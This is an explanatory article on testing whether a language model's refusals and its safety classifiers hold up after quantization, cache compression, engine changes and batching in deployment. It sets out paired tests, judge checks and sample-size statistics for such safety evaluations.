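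California's SB 53 also leaves out companies that only host someone else's open weights, because it applies to companies that train frontier models. These hosts make many of the choices about quantization, caching and serving engines that can make a deployed model differ from the tested one. Both SB 53 and the safety chapter of the European code address catastrophic or systemic risks, so a modest fall in refusals of ordinary harmful requests might not count under either, even if the developer measured it.

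## How should a safety evaluation cover the deployed inference stack?

An evaluator can check whether a deployed model still refuses what the tested model refused by running the same prompts on both inference stacks and comparing each pair of answers. The measured effects justify a full test for every new low-bit build and every new serving engine. A change of batch size at 16-bit precision usually needs only a short test.

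### Reasons to test the exact stack

Builds with similar specifications can behave differently, so one build's refusal rate does not reliably predict another's. Twagirayezu and Mitra reject rules of thumb based on bit count and recommend separate safety audits for each model and task. Kaya found nothing that predicted which 4-bit builds would change in behavior, and advises testing each one against its original.

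Kadadekar concludes that, for the models and formats in the study, good quality scores never justify skipping a direct safety test. After refusal tests and a cross-check of the judges, Kadadekar rejected nine of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, one of the six Q4_K_M builds, and none of the 16 GGUF builds at 5 bits or more.

Changing the serving engine can change a model's safety behavior even when the weights stay the same. Verma cites a result from Pape and colleagues in which changing only the engine shifted the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 percentage points. In Verma's own tests, changing only the attention kernels within a single engine altered the text of 39 to 55 percent of answers. Evaluations often don't report which engine they used. Among the papers in Pape and colleagues' survey that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine.

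Even rare changes can affect many requests in a large service. If batching changes 0.16 percent of labels, as in Kadadekar's corrected estimate, a service that receives a million harmful requests would respond to about 1,600 of them differently. The real number could be higher or lower, because users' requests differ from test prompts. Some of those changes would be toward refusal, but refusing one user doesn't undo the harm of answering another.

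### Reasons to spend the effort elsewhere

Many measured effects are too small to matter much. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a paper on verifiable safety benchmarks, compared how often models produced toxic text at 2, 4 and 8 bits. The highest and lowest rates differed by 0.4 percentage points, or two answers in 500. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized three models to FP8, the share of safe answers to harmful English requests fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The standard deviation for the original models was larger, at 1.5 to 3.3 points.

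Sampling can change more answers than the inference stack does, and in Larsen's tests it changed far more than batching usually does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness score of Llama-based models but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones. Prompt wording matters too. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved accuracy by many points. An evaluator with a fixed budget might therefore learn more from extra prompts and repeated answers than from testing a second stack.

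This is a good argument for sampling properly, but the stack still matters. If an evaluator uses the deployed service's sampling settings, random variation averages out over enough answers. Repeating the tests on the original model, however many times, would not reveal the consistent shift caused by a particular quantized build.

The number of configurations is a more practical problem. Three chip types, three weight formats, two cache formats and two engine versions make 36 combinations. Testing each at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about two false alarms even if all 36 behaved identically. Kaya reduced this risk with a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

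But an operator only has to test the combinations that serve users, and the tests can be short. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes its refusal test as a 35-minute audit. If each combination took that long, testing all 36 would take 21 hours.

### Safeguards run on inference stacks too

Many services use a separate safety classifier to check requests and answers, but it may not catch everything the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model answers 2 percent of harmful requests when tested and 10 percent after it is quantized for deployment, and the classifier catches 80 percent of those answers in both cases. The share of harmful requests whose answers reach users still rises from 0.4 to 2 percent, so the deployed service fails five times as often as the tested one.

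The classifier is often a language model itself, like Meta's Llama Guard, so numerical errors can change its verdicts just as they change refusals.

In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) compressed one of these classifiers from 2.8 gigabytes to 0.4 to run on a phone. They compared the compressed classifier with the larger version in nine languages. The F1 score in the table combines the share of harmful items the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items the classifier marks as unsafe.

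| Language | F1, 16-bit | F1, 4-bit | False alarms, 16-bit | False alarms, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |

In an English-only test, the small classifier would have looked slightly better than the large one, but it raised six times as many false alarms in French and more than twice as many in German. Quantization may not be the cause, because Fedorov and colleagues also removed four of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the others and trained the result to imitate a larger classifier. Whatever the cause, an operator who replaces the large classifier with the small one gets a safeguard that behaves differently.

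Cleaner tests are scarce, and the ones that exist found small effects. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a classifier for harmful images whose accuracy fell slightly when its developers quantized the key-value cache to 4 bits. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) tests a safeguard that inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning. With NF4 quantization, the average harmfulness score on AdvBench rose from 1.3 to 1.4 in one model and fell from 1.4 to 1.3 in another. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) checks a model's activations for signs that someone has removed its safety training. The detector gave one modified model the same score at 16 and 4 bits.

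Those results are mildly reassuring about quantization, but a classifier can miss many harmful answers at any precision. On 86 human-labeled answers, Abbas and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 (1B) caught 56 percent of the harmful ones and WildGuard caught 82 percent. The sample included many difficult cases, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

Testing the whole service and counting the harmful answers that reach the user is the best way to find out whether safeguards make up for lost refusals. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends this kind of end-to-end testing for a different technology. The study found that software between the user and the model had caused failures, and that checking whether the transmitted data decoded to the intended audio would have caught one of them immediately. For a chat service,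 it makes sense to also record the model's own answer, because a working classifier could otherwise hide a large loss of refusals until someone changed or disabled it.

### A paired test

The published studies support most parts of a common procedure, in which the evaluator gives the same harmful prompts to the tested stack and the deployed one, with the same prompt template, system prompt and answer length. If the deployed service uses a different template or system prompt, the evaluator should test that change in a separate comparison. Otherwise, the evaluator won't know whether a difference in the results came from the stack or from the changed template or system prompt.

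Greedy decoding makes the comparison more sensitive, but if the service samples its answers, a second run should use the service's actual settings. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high temperatures. At high temperatures, the majority label from three answers was right only about 95 percent of the time.

The test should also include ordinary questions, which Kadadekar used as a control for batching, because they can reveal damage that a refusal test would misclassify. When Kaya gave 200 harmless prompts to an MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B, 10.5 percent of the replies ran past their natural end and included a made-up next message from the user. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma 7B with another method, SmoothQuant, its share of safe answers fell from 93 percent to zero. Its share of unsafe answers also fell to zero, because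 almost all the output was unusable.

The procedure needs a comparison that should show no effect, and the simplest is two runs of the tested stack. Kaya did this and also compared the original models with 8-bit builds, which changed up to 10 percent of labels with no detectable net shift. But an 8-bit build isn't always a suitable baseline, because answers with LLM.int8() depend on the batch. Abbas and colleagues recommend running LLM.int8() one prompt at a time, or at least using the same batches and padding at every precision.

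Comparing the original model with itself matters even more when outputs are sampled. Two sampled runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B disagreed on 15.1 percent of Kaya's prompts, while the original and its 4-bit build disagreed on 18.1 percent. An evaluator who made only the second comparison might attribute all 18.1 percent to quantization.

### Checking the judge

The judge should run on the same stack for both sets of answers. A convenient way to do this is to generate all the answers before labeling any, as Xu and colleagues did in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They then removed the chat model from the GPU and loaded WildGuard to label the answers together. They did this because the two models didn't fit on one GPU, but it also separates the judge's arithmetic from that of the model under test.

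Even a fixed judge can change its verdicts between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model compared pairs of answers, and an identical rerun changed its verdict on 21.2 percent of prompts, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. A safety judge could change its verdicts less often, because recognizing a refusal may be easier than deciding which of two answers is better. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by having the judge label the same answers twice.

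People should then read the answers whose labels changed, without knowing which stack produced them. In Kadadekar's batching study, this review removed 46 of 63 apparent changes. But reviewers who read only these answers won't see changes that the judge missed, because the judge gave those answers the same label both times. Kaya therefore labeled every pair on which the judge's verdicts differed, plus random samples of the rest.

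For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found no harm in either reply for 393 pairs. Kaya read 25 of them, so each stood for about 16 pairs in the final estimate. One missed change could move the result by almost 3 percentage points (16 of 562 prompts), which helps explain why the interval around Kaya's human-labeled estimate was so wide. Reading more of the pairs that seem unchanged would narrow the interval.

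The final report should give churn and net shift separately, along with the number of changes in each direction. Abbas and colleagues recommend paired tests with counts of changed items, and Kaya also separates the two measures.

### How many prompts are enough?

If each prompt independently has a chance $p$ of changing its label, the chance of seeing at least one change in $n$ prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

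At a rate of 0.16 percent, 100 prompts give only a 15 percent chance of seeing a change, and AdvBench's 520 give 57 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 1,870 prompts:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0016)}\approx 1{,}870$$

The same formula shows what an evaluator can conclude from a test with no changes. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95 percent level is the one for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, this works out to roughly

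$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an evaluator tests 520 prompts and finds no changes, the true rate of changes is probably below 0.58 percent. If 1,870 prompts show no changes, the rate is probably below 0.16 percent, which still allows up to 1,600 changes per million requests. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 prompts with no changes.

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Near-copies of the same request tend to change together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. Larsen removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 491 prompts from AdvBench.

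Using borderline prompts, which the model could either refuse or answer, reduces the number of prompts a test needs. Kadadekar repeated the first batching study on a smaller, enriched set, and the uncorrected rate of label changes rose from 0.51 to 1.68 percent. At that rate, 177 prompts would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one change. Evaluators could find borderline prompts by sampling the original model several times on each request and keeping the requests that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, though no study has tested this method for this purpose. The rate measured on these prompts would overstate how often ordinary requests are affected.

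### Is the net shift more than chance?

Suppose an evaluator runs 500 harmful prompts on two stacks and gets these invented results:

| | Deployed stack refuses | Deployed stack complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested stack refuses** | 440 | 10 |
| **Tested stack complies** | 2 | 48 |

The refusal rate falls from 90.0 to 88.4 percent. Twelve labels changed, so churn is 2.4 percent and the net shift is −1.6 points.

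The exact McNemar test, which Kaya and Abbas and colleagues both used, looks only at the 12 changes. If the two stacks had the same underlying refusal rate, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Out of $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible sequences of 12 tosses, one has no heads, 12 have one and 66 have two. Doubling the total, to include results that are just as lopsided the other way, gives

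$$p=\frac{2\,(1+12+66)}{4{,}096}=0.039$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, just below the usual 5 percent threshold. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and compared 450 refusals with 442 as if they came from separate sets of prompts, that probability would have been about 40 percent, and the loss would have looked like noise.

The same net loss can be much weaker evidence. If 30 labels had changed toward compliance and 22 toward refusal, the model would still have refused eight fewer prompts, but $p$ would be 0.33.

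A small $p$ shows that the refusal rate changed but not why, since random errors alone can lower a high refusal rate. It also doesn't show that the change is large. In the first example, a 90 percent confidence interval for the net shift runs from about −2.7 to −0.5 percentage points. Kaya treats two builds as equivalent if this interval lies within 5 points of zero, so by that standard the loss would be real but negligible. A service with millions of users might reasonably choose a stricter limit, but it should do so before seeing the results.

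The McNemar test is of little use when changes are very rare. Five changes in the same direction give a $p$ of 0.06, so significance requires at least six. At a churn of 0.16 percent, six changes would take about 3,750 prompts on average, and all six would have to be in the same direction. For ordinary batching, an evaluator can usually put an upper bound on churn but can't determine its direction.

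### What to test first, and when to test again

Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first, then batching with the exact model and kernels that will serve users, and finally the mix of requests in a batch. Twagirayezu and Mitra consider 8-bit GPTQ broadly acceptable but call for testing every 4-bit deployment.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) suggests fixing the model file, quantization, context length and serving stack, and rerunning the benchmark whenever one of them changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* adds some factors that are easier to overlook, since rules for routing requests between versions, automatic scaling policies and compilation for a particular chip can all affect a deployed model without changing its original weights.

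Running a full test after every such change would be expensive and, given the measured effects, is probably unnecessary. The last column of the table is an inference from those effects, not a published rule.

| Change | Largest relevant effect measured | Test it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| New weight build at 4 bits or fewer | Refusals down 68 points | Full |
| Key-value cache at 4 bits or fewer, or in FP8 | Refusals down 89 points at 4 bits and 30 in FP8 | Full |
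| New serving engine | Jailbreak success moved 8.9 points | Full |
| 8-bit activations | Refusals up 10 points in one small model; another model's output became unusable | Full |
| New type of chip | Text often changes; effect on refusals unknown | Full the first time |
| 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations | About 3 points | Short |
| New kernel or batch setting at 16 bits | Churn of about 0.16 percent | Short |

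A full test could use about 1,900 harmful prompts, a set of harmless ones and human checks of the changed labels. A short test could use 500 harmful prompts with greedy decoding. If labels changed on 1 percent of such prompts, the short test would have a 99 percent chance of showing at least one change. Kadadekar suggests a similar light check for batching. The operator compares outputs at the real batch setting and investigates further only if the text is unstable or refusals change.

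A new batch setting should get a full test instead of a short one if the model uses 8-bit activations, because rearranging a batch changed up to 10 percent of refusal labels with such activations. A kernel update can also contain an ordinary bug, whose effect has no upper limit, so engineers should run unit tests at the service's batch sizes before the short test.

After a safety evaluation, a chip may develop a fault, or a provider may replace the model behind an API without telling its customers. *Three Invisible Failure Modes* advises customers to treat a safety result as valid for one service on one date, and to repeat the test on a schedule. For an operator, a short daily test on each server would serve the same purpose.
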